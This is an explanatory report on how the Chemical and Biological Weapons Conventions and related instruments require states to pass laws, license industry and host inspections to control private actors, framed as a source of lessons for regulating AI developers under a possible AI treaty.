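# How arms control treaties oblige states to control private actors, and what this suggests for AI developers

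## How a treaty between states reaches private actors

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states limit certain weapons, give them up or promise never to acquire them. Governments negotiated most of these treaties with each other's arsenals in mind, but many chemical plants, biological laboratories and nuclear facilities belong to companies or universities, and a small group with enough skill can make some of the banned weapons without a government's help. Several treaties therefore oblige each state to pass laws against private misuse and, in some cases, to license, inspect and report on lawful industry. National implementation is the legal term for the laws, regulations, agencies and enforcement a state uses to carry out a treaty at home.

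A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) that restrained only governments would likewise miss most of the activity, because private companies train the majority of the most capable general-purpose models. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide what states must demand of these developers. States have about fifty years of experience with such duties under weapons treaties.

### Why a ban on state programmes leaves a gap

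The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement "concluded between States" under international law. A party is a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A company cannot be a party, so it cannot breach the treaty. International criminal law is a partial exception because it holds individuals directly responsible for war crimes and a few other grave acts. But a private person who builds a weapon in peacetime is generally liable only under national law.

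Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A government laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon puts its state in breach, but a sect that does the same in secret normally does not. Under the legal test of attribution, a private act counts as the state's own only in special circumstances, such as when the state directed it. Private groups have made chemical weapons before. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) warns of a growing risk that terrorists will obtain biological weapons, which its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) describes as relatively easy to develop, transfer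 and conceal.

Negotiators dealt with this by having each state promise to stop people and firms under its jurisdiction or control from making the weapon, as well as to abstain from it itself. The duty still falls on the state. It applies to private actors, meaning any person, company or group that is not an organ of a state, only through national law.

### The four regimes

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans a whole category of weapon, and Article IV requires states parties to apply the ban to private actors. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 states parties. Four more states have signed but not ratified the convention, and another four have done neither.

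The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 states parties. It goes further into private business than the BWC does, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers it, verifies activity at commercial chemical plants as well as government sites.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 under its power to bind every UN member, so, unlike a treaty, it did not need states to ratify it. It requires states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned, which excludes a private chemical company working within its licence.

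Nuclear security rests mainly on two conventions. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material was signed on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). An Amendment adopted in 2005 extends it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport; it took effect in May 2016. In July 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Marking a Milestone* counted 165 parties to the convention and 138 to the Amendment. The other treaty, the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, obliges states to criminalize a number of acts involving nuclear and radioactive material. It has been in force since July 2007, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency lists 127 parties in *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*.

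### The chain from treaty to firm

A treaty reaches private actors through several steps. The treaty obliges the state to act, the state passes a statute, a regulator applies the statute, and firms and individuals must then obey it. In some regimes, the state also reports to an international body. The process can fail at any of these steps, and the failures look quite different from one another.

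Article VII of the CWC states the obligation most clearly. Each party must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (human beings, and bodies such as companies) from doing anything the convention forbids to a state. It must enact penal legislation to that effect and extend it to its own nationals abroad. Article IV of the BWC calls more loosely for "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities, and UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* adds that what is necessary depends on each state's circumstances and legal system. This loose wording makes it hard to say when a state has done too little. A state's failure to join is easier to identify, and it leaves a territory where private actors may face no such law. UNODA argues for wider membership of the BWC partly because it would leave fewer places where bioterrorists can act with impunity.

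Many failures occur because a state has not passed a law to implement the treaty. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 27 of the 193 parties had either reported having no implementing law or supplied no information about one. Twenty-five of the 27 had told the OPCW of a draft, but some states acknowledged that theirs had been stuck for years. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its internal law to excuse failing to perform a treaty, so a stalled bill is no defence. But until the bill passes, local prosecutors have no treaty-based offence to charge.

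A statute can also fall out of date. The CWC's controls rely on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Changes to Schedule 1 took effect for every party in June 2020, but five years later the OPCW could confirm that they had legal effect in only 82 states. This is partly because some legislatures copied the lists into their own laws and may have to amend them whenever the treaty's list changes, while others refer to the list in the treaty.

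Courts can narrow a statute too. In 2014 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction of Carol Anne Bond, whom federal prosecutors had charged under the American law implementing the CWC after she attacked another person with toxic chemicals. Bettauer (2014), in *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority*, explains that six justices accepted that the wording of the law covered the attacks but presumed that Congress had not meant to intrude on a purely local crime, which is normally a matter for the individual US states. Those states could still prosecute such an attack under their own criminal law, so the ruling left a smaller gap in enforcement than it might seem. But someone who read only the treaty and the statute would have misjudged how far federal law reached.

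Under the CWC, the regulator is the national authority, the office that each state designates to deal with the OPCW. In July 2025, every party except Somalia had one. Their capacity varies greatly because each state chooses its office's size and powers. According to OPCW guidance, one or two people inside an existing ministry may be enough where there is little chemical industry to declare, whereas a state with a large industry may need a separate agency. Even an adequately staffed office can be ill-informed. A number of governments told the OPCW that they lacked a full overview of their own relevant laws, and ministries do not always tell the national authority when rules change. The BWC does not require a national authority. Since 2006, its review conferences have only encouraged parties to name a contact point.

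The state relies on firms for information it does not already have. An OPCW checklist for legislators calls for requiring people and companies to report the data the state needs for its declarations, the formal reports it owes on chemicals and facilities in its territory. A small manufacturer may fail to report because it does not know that its product is on a schedule or that its output has crossed a reporting threshold, and another may deliberately keep quiet. Someone who wants a weapon will not register at all, so the state can rely only on its criminal law, police and customs officers to deal with that person.

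Weaknesses in any earlier step also affect the state's report to the international body. If no law compels firms to supply data, a government may submit a nearly empty return, which can be hard to distinguish from that of a country with no relevant industry. The OPCW's survey of national laws also relies on what states choose to report. In 2025, 136 parties answered, including only 9 of the 27 with no reported legislation, so information is scarcest about the states where treaty obligations are least likely to reach private actors. Parties to the BWC have agreed to exchange annual forms, known as confidence-building measures, whose subjects include laboratories, vaccine plants and national legislation.

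### Why a crime almost always needs a statute

In some countries, a judge can apply a treaty directly, as though the legislature had enacted it. Lawyers call such a treaty self-executing. In other countries, a treaty has no effect in court until the legislature passes a law to carry it out. *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (Dodge 2013) describes three approaches. Some countries apply treaties directly even in criminal cases, and have done so with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Others require legislation in both civil and criminal cases. The United States, among others, allows direct application in civil cases but not in criminal ones.

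Treaties are hardest to apply directly to private actors in criminal law, because most legal systems forbid courts to punish anyone except under a law that defined the offence beforehand. A sentence such as "each State Party shall prohibit" is addressed to governments and does not define an offence, set a penalty or name a court. Under the CWC's text, states are expected to supply these elements. UNODA likewise argues that all BWC parties need implementing measures, whatever their legal system, because the convention lacks the specific provisions that would let it apply automatically.

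Whether a treaty alone can create a federal crime is an old question in American law. In 1793 the federal government prosecuted a man named Henfield for violating US treaties, without a statute to base the charge on. The prosecution failed, and Congress passed a Neutrality Act the next year. Dodge, who had filed a brief in *Bond v. United States* defending the chemical weapons law, treats it as the general rule that a treaty alone cannot create a federal crime. Marty Lederman, another legal scholar, replied that the Supreme Court has never settled the point. The disagreement matters little for the CWC, because the Court said in *Bond* that the convention creates obligations only for states parties and does not become enforceable federal law until Congress legislates. The president cannot take Congress's place by decree either. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*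 (2014) recounts an earlier case, *Medellín*, in which the Court refused to let the president give domestic force to a ruling of the International Court of Justice but made clear that Congress could.

### Prohibiting and regulating

A statute can prohibit an activity or regulate it. A prohibition forbids everyone from doing something, such as making a nerve agent to kill people, and punishes whoever does it. Regulation allows an activity on conditions, such as holding a licence, keeping records or admitting inspectors. A state might need both to deal with a chemical like thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which is also one step away from mustard gas. Banning thiodiglycol outright would punish printers, but if the state banned only mustard gas, it would not learn from that law who holds the ingredient.

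VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London organisation that helps governments draft implementing laws, separates penal measures from control measures. Penal measures criminalise developing, making, holding, transferring or using chemical weapons, or helping someone else do so. Control measures include licensing work with scheduled chemicals and collecting data from industry. VERTIC lists enforcement measures separately, since both other kinds need people to monitor plants and prosecute offenders. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires states to apply their controls without hampering economic and technological development, a constraint that hardly arises with a plain ban on weapons.

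Regulation also takes more resources than prohibition. A parliament can pass a prohibition quickly and leave enforcement to the police, but regulation needs a permanent office, technical staff and regular information from firms, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Results and effort

Treaty duties also differ in what counts as breaking them. An obligation of result requires the state to bring about a stated outcome, and the state breaches it if that outcome does not occur. An obligation of conduct, or of effort, requires the state to try properly, a standard lawyers call due diligence. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice explained that a state under an obligation of conduct acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it takes every available measure and the harm happens anyway.

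Enacting a criminal law and designating a national authority look like obligations of result, because an outsider can check whether the state has done them. Preventing every secret laboratory looks more like an obligation of effort, since no government can guarantee it. This sorting is approximate. The Court warned that the line between the two types is not strict, that neither is automatically the heavier burden, and that each provision must be read on its own terms. It added that a state does not meet an obligation of result by adopting a policy "as a mere formality"; the measures must be able to achieve the goal. The Court was interpreting climate treaties, so its reasoning applies to weapons only by analogy. If it does apply, a state that copies a model statute into its law and never enforces it may still be in breach.

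Neither a chemical attack by a sect nor a decade without one is enough to prove whether the state met a duty of effort.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence covers every step from a treaty to the private actors it is meant to control. Treaty texts and the Security Council's resolution show what obligations states have, including whether they must prohibit private activity, regulate it or both, but not whether states have met them. Court rulings help clarify how much effort a state owes when the danger comes from a private actor, which the texts often leave open.

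The main source on statutes is what governments report about their own laws. These reports can show whether a law exists and what it covers, but a country may have a law without inspectors to enforce it. Inspections test whether firms' activities match what states declare, while outside indices and statistical studies can help show whether countries with fuller laws control dangerous materials better. Case histories of attacks, smuggling and prosecutions show where controls failed in practice. There are few of them, and they overrepresent failures because there is no record of the plots that licensing rules discouraged.

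AI treaty drafts and existing national laws on AI show which of these steps anyone has proposed or built for AI developers so far. Drafters of AI treaties and laws can learn more from arms control if regulators can find and measure AI development as they can a chemical plant or a store of uranium.

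## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

The CWC deals with private actors mainly in two articles. Article VII requires each state to outlaw chemical weapons work by anyone under its authority, and Article VI requires it to supervise the lawful chemical industry. The Verification Annex, which is nearly a hundred pages long, sets out what governments must report and what international inspectors may see, with specific quantities and time limits.

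### Article VII: the ban on private weapons work

The basic prohibitions are in Article I, which addresses only states. Under the OPCW's official edition of the treaty, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a state may not develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. It also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do what the treaty forbids, or use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

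Paragraph 1(a) of Article VII extends these bans to people and companies by requiring each state to outlaw "any activity prohibited to a State Party under this Convention". That wording covers more than Article I, because the Verification Annex adds its own prohibitions, mostly on trade. The OPCW expects national penal law to cover those too. A trader who exports certain industrial chemicals to a country outside the treaty, without the required assurances about their use, should therefore face punishment even if nobody intended to make a weapon.

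The rest of paragraph 1 sets out where the ban applies. Subparagraph (a) covers a state's territory and any other place under its jurisdiction. Subparagraph (b) adds that the state must not permit banned activity in any place under its control, which would include land its army occupies. Subparagraph (c) extends the ban to nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons". A government must therefore be able to prosecute a citizen who makes nerve agent in a foreign plant, but the convention does not oblige it to prosecute the company that employs the citizen, even if the company is headquartered at home. The country where the plant stands should deal with the company, provided it has joined the treaty and passed a law to implement it.

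Paragraph 2 requires parties to cooperate and to give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance", since a suspect, a supplier and the evidence may be in three different countries. It does not specify which form is appropriate or require extradition. Paragraph 3 requires states to give the highest priority to people's safety and environmental protection while carrying out the treaty.

The remaining paragraphs concern relations with the OPCW. Each state must designate a national authority (paragraph 4), inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted (paragraph 5), protect information it receives in confidence (paragraph 6) and assist the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff (paragraph 7). Paragraph 5 sets no deadline or format for reporting these measures.

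Article VII leaves much to each state. It sets no minimum sentence and does not specify whether a company should face criminal or only administrative penalties. Two states could both formally comply with it and set very different punishments for the same act.

### What counts as a chemical weapon

Article II of the convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. All toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) are chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this definition the general purpose criterion. It covers new poison gases, which a fixed list would miss, and allows the ordinary uses that many toxic chemicals have.

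The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military purposes that do not depend on the toxicity of a chemical as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Chlorine shows how the rule works. It is on none of the convention's three schedules, and waterworks use it every day. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* also gives it as an example of a choking agent, a gas that injures the lungs until they fill with fluid. A waterworks can lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine, but the same cylinder becomes a chemical weapon once someone acquires it to gas a crowd.

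The condition about types and quantities, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency, matters because intentions are hard to prove, and a prosecutor who cannot prove them may still be able to show how much of a chemical the suspect had. A laboratory that tests detectors may have good reason to keep a few grams of sarin. If it kept fifty kilograms, it would fail the condition whatever its stated purpose, because no amount of detector testing would need that much.

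The definition also covers chemicals that the drafters had never heard of. Novichok nerve agents were on no schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the general purpose criterion already made them chemical weapons. States agreed in 2019 to add them to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the Annex on Chemicals since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The schedules list the chemicals that governments must report and inspectors check, not everything the treaty bans, so a legislature that outlaws only the scheduled chemicals has banned less than the treaty requires.

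Such a broad test of purpose gives people who handle toxic chemicals less certainty than a list would, and prosecutors can apply it to conduct far removed from warfare, as they did in *Bond v. United States*.

### Article VI: supervising lawful industry

Article VI first gives every party the right to make, acquire, keep, transfer and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. Paragraph 2 then imposes two duties. The state must adopt "the necessary measures to ensure" that people use toxic chemicals and their precursors only for permitted purposes anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This duty covers every toxic chemical, including chlorine. The state must also submit to verification, meaning data reporting and on-site inspection, but this narrower duty covers only scheduled chemicals, the facilities that handle them and certain other large plants.

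The first of these duties can be read as a duty of result or of effort. "Ensure" suggests the former and "necessary measures" the latter, and it is unclear from the text whether a careful government would be in breach if one drum of chemicals were diverted. The second duty is much easier to check because the Verification Annex sets dates and quantities for it. A state must make its first declaration within 30 days of the convention entering into force for that state, and further declarations every year.

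Besides its rule against hampering economic development, Article VI protects business by requiring the Technical Secretariat to avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemical activity.

### The thresholds

The level of control depends on how useful a chemical is for weapons and how much of it industry needs. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with very few peaceful uses, including nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as mustard gas, and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 contains some toxic chemicals and many precursors that industry makes in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics manufacturers now use in bulk.

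For Schedule 1, the convention sets a ceiling for the whole country. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, counting everything in government and private hands. It may use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility" that the state has approved, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each, and those larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres between them. There are three exceptions:

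- The state may approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- It may approve further facilities to make between 100 g and 10 kg a year each for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.
- Laboratories may make less than 100 g a year each for those same three purposes without any declaration or inspection under the treaty.

A government can keep to a national ceiling only if it knows what each laboratory holds. Britain tracks this through licensing. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which houses the British national authority, licensed 11 organisations in 2025 to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Only two of the 11 were allowed to produce the chemicals. Licence holders must report what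 they make and use each year, and the department gives the one-tonne ceiling as one reason for the system.

The rules for the other categories apply to individual plants and sites. The Verification Annex sets one threshold for declaration and, in most cases, a higher one for inspection.

| Category | The state must declare a site above | The OPCW may inspect above | Minimum notice; maximum length of inspection |
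|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production at an approved facility | Any declared facility | Detailed procedures in an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2A, chemical marked with an asterisk | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year | 48 hours; 96 hours |
| Schedule 2A, other chemicals | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year | 48 hours; 96 hours |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours; 96 hours |
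| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours; 24 hours |
| Other plants: unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year across the site | 200 tonnes a year across the site | 120 hours; 24 hours |
| Other plants: those with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes a year of one such chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes a year of one such chemical at one plant | 120 hours; 24 hours |

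The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume a chemical, while the Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production. Under the treaty, producing a chemical means forming it by a reaction, processing means purifying or blending it without changing it into another chemical, and consuming means converting it into another chemical. An ink maker that buys and uses two tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical therefore becomes a declarable site, but a factory does not become one by buying and using up 500 tonnes of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical.

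"Discrete organic chemicals" covers nearly all carbon compounds, so the last two rows include much of the ordinary chemical industry. These plants make nothing on the schedules, but the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that their versatile production capabilities make them relevant. The declaration threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because these elements are found in chemical weapons such as sarin (phosphorus and fluorine) and mustard gas (sulfur). Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

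The annex also limits how often sites may be inspected. No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or other site may receive more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and other sites combined, a country may receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to 20 in total. A country with 60 such sites could receive six of these inspections a year, and one with 340 or more could receive 20. In a country with a large industry, most of these sites will therefore not be inspected in a given year, and the OPCW relies on random selection to keep all their operators uncertain about when inspectors will come.

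### A firm that makes 12 tonnes

Suppose a firm makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient used to make mustard gas, at one plant in 2026 and sells it to ink and dye manufacturers. Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2. The firm's government must declare the plant because its output exceeds one tonne, and the OPCW may inspect the plant because its output exceeds ten tonnes.

The government needs a national law to make the firm supply the data and admit inspectors. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does this for companies, universities and individuals. The national authority collects data from about 350 organisations a year and has a secure online database for their declarations. Collecting data is a larger task in a country with more industry. According to a passage on India's implementing law, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, officials would have to gather data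 continuously from "industrial units scattered all over the country".

For the site declaration, the government needs the following from the firm:

- the name, address and operator of the site, and the exact location of the plant within it;
- the plant's main activities, its production capacity for thiodiglycol, and whether it is dedicated to this work or makes other products too;
- the total amount of thiodiglycol that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year;
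- the amount it expects to produce, process or consume in the following year, and when;
- what the thiodiglycol is for, including the types of product made on site, the kind of domestic buyer and the countries to which the firm exports directly.

The government must send the OPCW the forecast for 2026 by 2 November 2025, 60 days before the year begins, and the actual figures by 31 March 2027, 90 days after it ends. If the firm decides during the year on a production run it had not forecast, the government must declare the run at least five days before it starts. National deadlines for firms must be earlier, because officials need time to check and compile the returns. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero sent its forecast of Schedule 2 and 3 activity for 2026 on 23 September 2025.

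The state also includes the 12 tonnes in a second declaration, of national totals. For each Schedule 2 chemical, it reports how much the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with imports and exports broken down by partner country. Firms below the site threshold count towards these totals, so if a competitor makes 800 kg of thiodiglycol, the government has to find out about it even though the site needs no declaration of its own. In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied data for the national totals on Schedules 2 and 3, while only nine submitted a Schedule 2 declaration of past activity. If British law required data only from sites above the thresholds, it would miss most of these organisations.

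The firm remains subject to inspection for some time after its output falls, because the thresholds apply to the previous three calendar years as well as the coming one. If it cuts production to nine tonnes a year from 2027, the 12 tonnes it produced in 2026 still keep the site open to inspection until the end of 2029. This makes it harder to escape scrutiny by dropping just below the threshold for a year.

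OPCW inspectors should first visit the site within a year of the first declaration. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority, NACWC, tells producers of more than ten tonnes to expect an inspection on that schedule. The OPCW must give the government at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site. The team may stay for up to 96 hours, unless both sides agree to extend the visit. It aims in particular to verify that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there, that the quantities match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol to a forbidden use. The inspectors can examine the lines that feed the reaction vessels, the storage areas, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They also check records and take samples to look for scheduled chemicals that the state has not declared.

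Routine inspections cover only sites that the state has declared to the OPCW, so a firm that hides its output from its own government will not be routinely inspected. The convention also lets another state party request a challenge inspection at a site it suspects, declared or not. The inspected state learns the location as little as 12 hours before the team arrives in the country, and must provide access inside the suspected site's perimeter no later than 108 hours after the arrival. A challenge inspection happens only if another state suspects a violation and is willing to act on its suspicion.

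### How the convention protects trade secrets

The firm's declaration contains information that its competitors would like to have. Other states parties can ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 2 sites, which gives each site's operator, address, main activities and the name of the chemical. The list leaves out the plant's capacity, the tonnages and the customers, which only the OPCW receives.

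During a visit, the government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors must do their job in the least intrusive way possible. They concentrate on the declared plant. If they ask to see other parts of the site, an agreement between the state and the OPCW for that facility governs their access. Where no agreement exists, the rules of "managed access" apply, which let staff remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can also have sample analysis restricted to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products, so that it doesn't reveal the rest of the firm's recipe.

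Managed access lets a state keep some things covered, but the state must still make every reasonable effort to show that they have nothing to do with chemical weapons, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. In a challenge inspection, the state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account any constitutional rules on property rights and searches. It may not use these provisions to conceal a breach.

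After the visit, the inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. OPCW staff may not disclose confidential information even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after their departure. The Secretariat must store data in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows.

Most of these protections belong to the inspected state, so a company depends on its government to invoke them. If an inspector leaks a formula, the OPCW's Director-General can discipline the inspector and, in serious cases, waive the inspector's immunity from prosecution or lawsuits. But under the OPCW's official text, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, so the company has no claim against the OPCW itself.

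### Why industry accepted inspection

Chemical companies helped shape these rules. While diplomats negotiated the convention in Geneva, industry associations advised them on how chemical plants worked. Several governments also held trial inspections at operating factories to find out what inspectors needed to see. In September 1989, Australia hosted a conference of governments and company representatives in Canberra, where the industry publicly supported a ban.

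Chemical manufacturers supported the convention partly because they did not want the public to associate their products with poison gas. They also wanted to protect their trade. The convention allows parties to buy and sell Schedule 2 chemicals only with other parties, a rule that took full effect three years after the treaty entered into force. A company whose government did not join would therefore lose customers. American manufacturers used this argument when they urged the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1997.

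Many of the annex's details also limit the burden on companies. Schedule 3 producers report their output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. States generally need not declare mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical. Inspections of plants that make only unscheduled chemicals were not due to begin until the treaty's fourth year. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, but since 1999 a rule change has let them give notice at the time of transfer for up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use.

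### Initial and additional measures

Articles VI and VII do not come with a checklist, so an outsider comparing national laws needs one. In 2013 the parties agreed on new criteria for the OPCW to use, because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective. The criteria begin with seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no declarable chemical plants:

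1. definitions of the treaty's main terms, such as "chemical weapons", "toxic chemicals", "precursors" and "purposes not prohibited";
2. a control regime for scheduled and toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports of scheduled chemicals;
3. a ban on the activities that the convention prohibits;
4. penalties for breaking the law;
5. application of the criminal law to the state's nationals abroad;
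6. a legal basis for issuing more detailed regulations;
7. a national authority.

Even a country without a chemical industry needs the second measure, because it may import scheduled chemicals or serve as a transit point for them. The sixth measure lets ministries issue technical rules without a new act of parliament each time. The OPCW is flexible about the form these laws take. Some countries spread their provisions across a general penal code where the treaty's definitions do not fit. The OPCW then considers whether other rules bring those definitions into national law. As of July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties had reported laws covering all seven measures.

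States with declarable industry need "additional measures", which vary with what their industry does. Their laws must enable them to:

- collect the information for initial declarations, including lists of plants that make unscheduled chemicals;
- license facilities that produce Schedule 1 chemicals;
- obtain annual reports on the production of scheduled chemicals, and on the processing and consumption of those in Schedule 2;
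- guarantee OPCW inspectors access to plants, including for challenge inspections, and cooperation from the staff there;
- protect the confidential information that they collect.

A state with only the initial measures could punish the thiodiglycol firm's owner for making mustard gas and could track the thiodiglycol that crosses its borders. Without the measures on the second list, it might have no legal power to make the firm report the 12 tonnes or admit an inspector.

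## What Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires

For biological weapons, the duty to control private actors rests mainly on one sentence in Article IV, which requires each state party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of the weapons that Article I bans. The convention has no annex setting quantities or deadlines for this duty, so a government deciding whether it must license a university's anthrax research has to rely on this wording and on what later conferences agreed about it.

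### The wording

Article IV does not mention legislation. Pearson and Sims (1998), in a University of Bradford briefing paper on national implementation, found that few parties had reported any response to it. Most that had reported one had either passed a law giving Article I domestic effect or decided that their existing laws were enough. The words "any necessary measures" allow both courses, since a country whose criminal code already punishes making biological weapons may need nothing more. But no international inspectorate checks whether a government is right that its existing laws are enough.

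The duty to "prohibit and prevent" requires more than a ban. Filippa Lentzos's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (UNIDIR, 2019) treats "prevent" as a much stricter criterion than "prohibit", and as the only part of the treaty that introduces the idea of enforcement. To prevent private weapons work, a state needs officials who look for it, and probably also rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens, because a criminal law often applies only after someone has obtained them. Even so, the duty is to take measures, which reads more like an obligation of effort than one of result.

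The phrase "in accordance with its constitutional processes" lets each state choose the form of its measures, but the state must still take them. Boris Yeltsin, for example, implemented the convention in Russian law by presidential decree in April 1992. The article sets no deadline, and some legislatures took a long time. Belgium's law took from 1972 to 1978, and the American one from 1973 to 1989.

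The duty covers a state's territory and anything "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere", which would include a military base abroad. It does not clearly cover a citizen who makes a weapon in another country, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly does.

The list of five activities also omits the use and transfer of weapons. The parties agreed in 1996 that the convention bans use in all circumstances, and Article III deals with transfers, but a legislature that only copied Article IV into its criminal code would criminalize neither.

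### Article III and exports

Article III forbids a state to transfer biological weapons, or the agents and equipment for them, directly or indirectly to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes companies and terrorist groups. It also forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce other states, groups of states or international organisations to acquire them, but this clause does not mention private actors. Diplomats usually read the article more broadly. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports on meetings in Geneva, describes it as a duty not to help anyone acquire biological weapons, "not just states".

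A government cannot keep this promise without monitoring its exporters. Guthrie points out that illicit trading networks have used companies whose governments did not know what the companies were doing. The 2006, 2011 and 2016 review conferences therefore called for "effective national export controls", so that officials would authorise transfers only for permitted uses. Several conferences have also warned parties not to use Article III to restrict trade for peaceful purposes, which Article X protects. So a state that refuses to license the sale of a fermenter may believe it is complying with Article III, while the buyer's government believes the refusal breaches Article X.

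### What the chemical convention has and this one lacks

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention does not explicitly require states to pass penal laws, and it has no industry declarations or inspectors. The treaty does not require a government to declare a vaccine plant, even one that grows bacteria in very large tanks. It has no counterpart to the OPCW, only an Implementation Support Unit with four full-time staff, who help governments but do not judge their compliance.

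The convention's negotiators knowingly left out verification. In 1968 the British government told them that "no verification is possible" in the usual sense of the term. Its 1969 draft treaty instead contained arrangements that diplomats later called functional substitutes for verification. According to UNIDIR, the United States and the Soviet Union then greatly weakened these arrangements, and Article IV is one of the four that survived. The other three provide for consultation between parties, complaints to the Security Council and help for a state that has suffered an attack.

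A ban on biological weapons is technically harder to verify than a ban on chemical ones. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare the tonnes that went in with the tonnes that came out. But organisms reproduce, so someone can take a few cells from a laboratory and grow more elsewhere, and the laboratory's accounts may show no loss. This leaves fewer international checks on biological weapons, so domestic law matters more for them than for chemical weapons. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention is much vaguer than the Chemical Weapons Convention about what that law must contain.

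### What review conferences have added

The parties hold a review conference about every five years. Most have ended with a declaration, adopted by consensus, on how the parties understand each article. In 1980 the conference called on states that had not yet taken the necessary measures to do so immediately. The 1986 conference repeated the call. It also recommended that states pass laws on the physical protection of laboratories, to stop people from entering without permission or removing pathogens, and that scientific and military courses teach about the ban.

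The conferences also asked parties to send the UN the texts of their laws. When Jozef Goldblat and Thomas Bernauer reviewed this in 1991, nobody could establish how many had done so, because the UN had mislaid the file in New York. Pearson and Sims thought that only about five states had. The 1991 conference then introduced an annual form with twelve yes-or-no answers about national bans, export controls and import controls. Fewer than twenty parties had responded by June 1992. The conference also invited each state, at the suggestion of the United States, to consider applying its measures to its nationals abroad, "if constitutionally possible".

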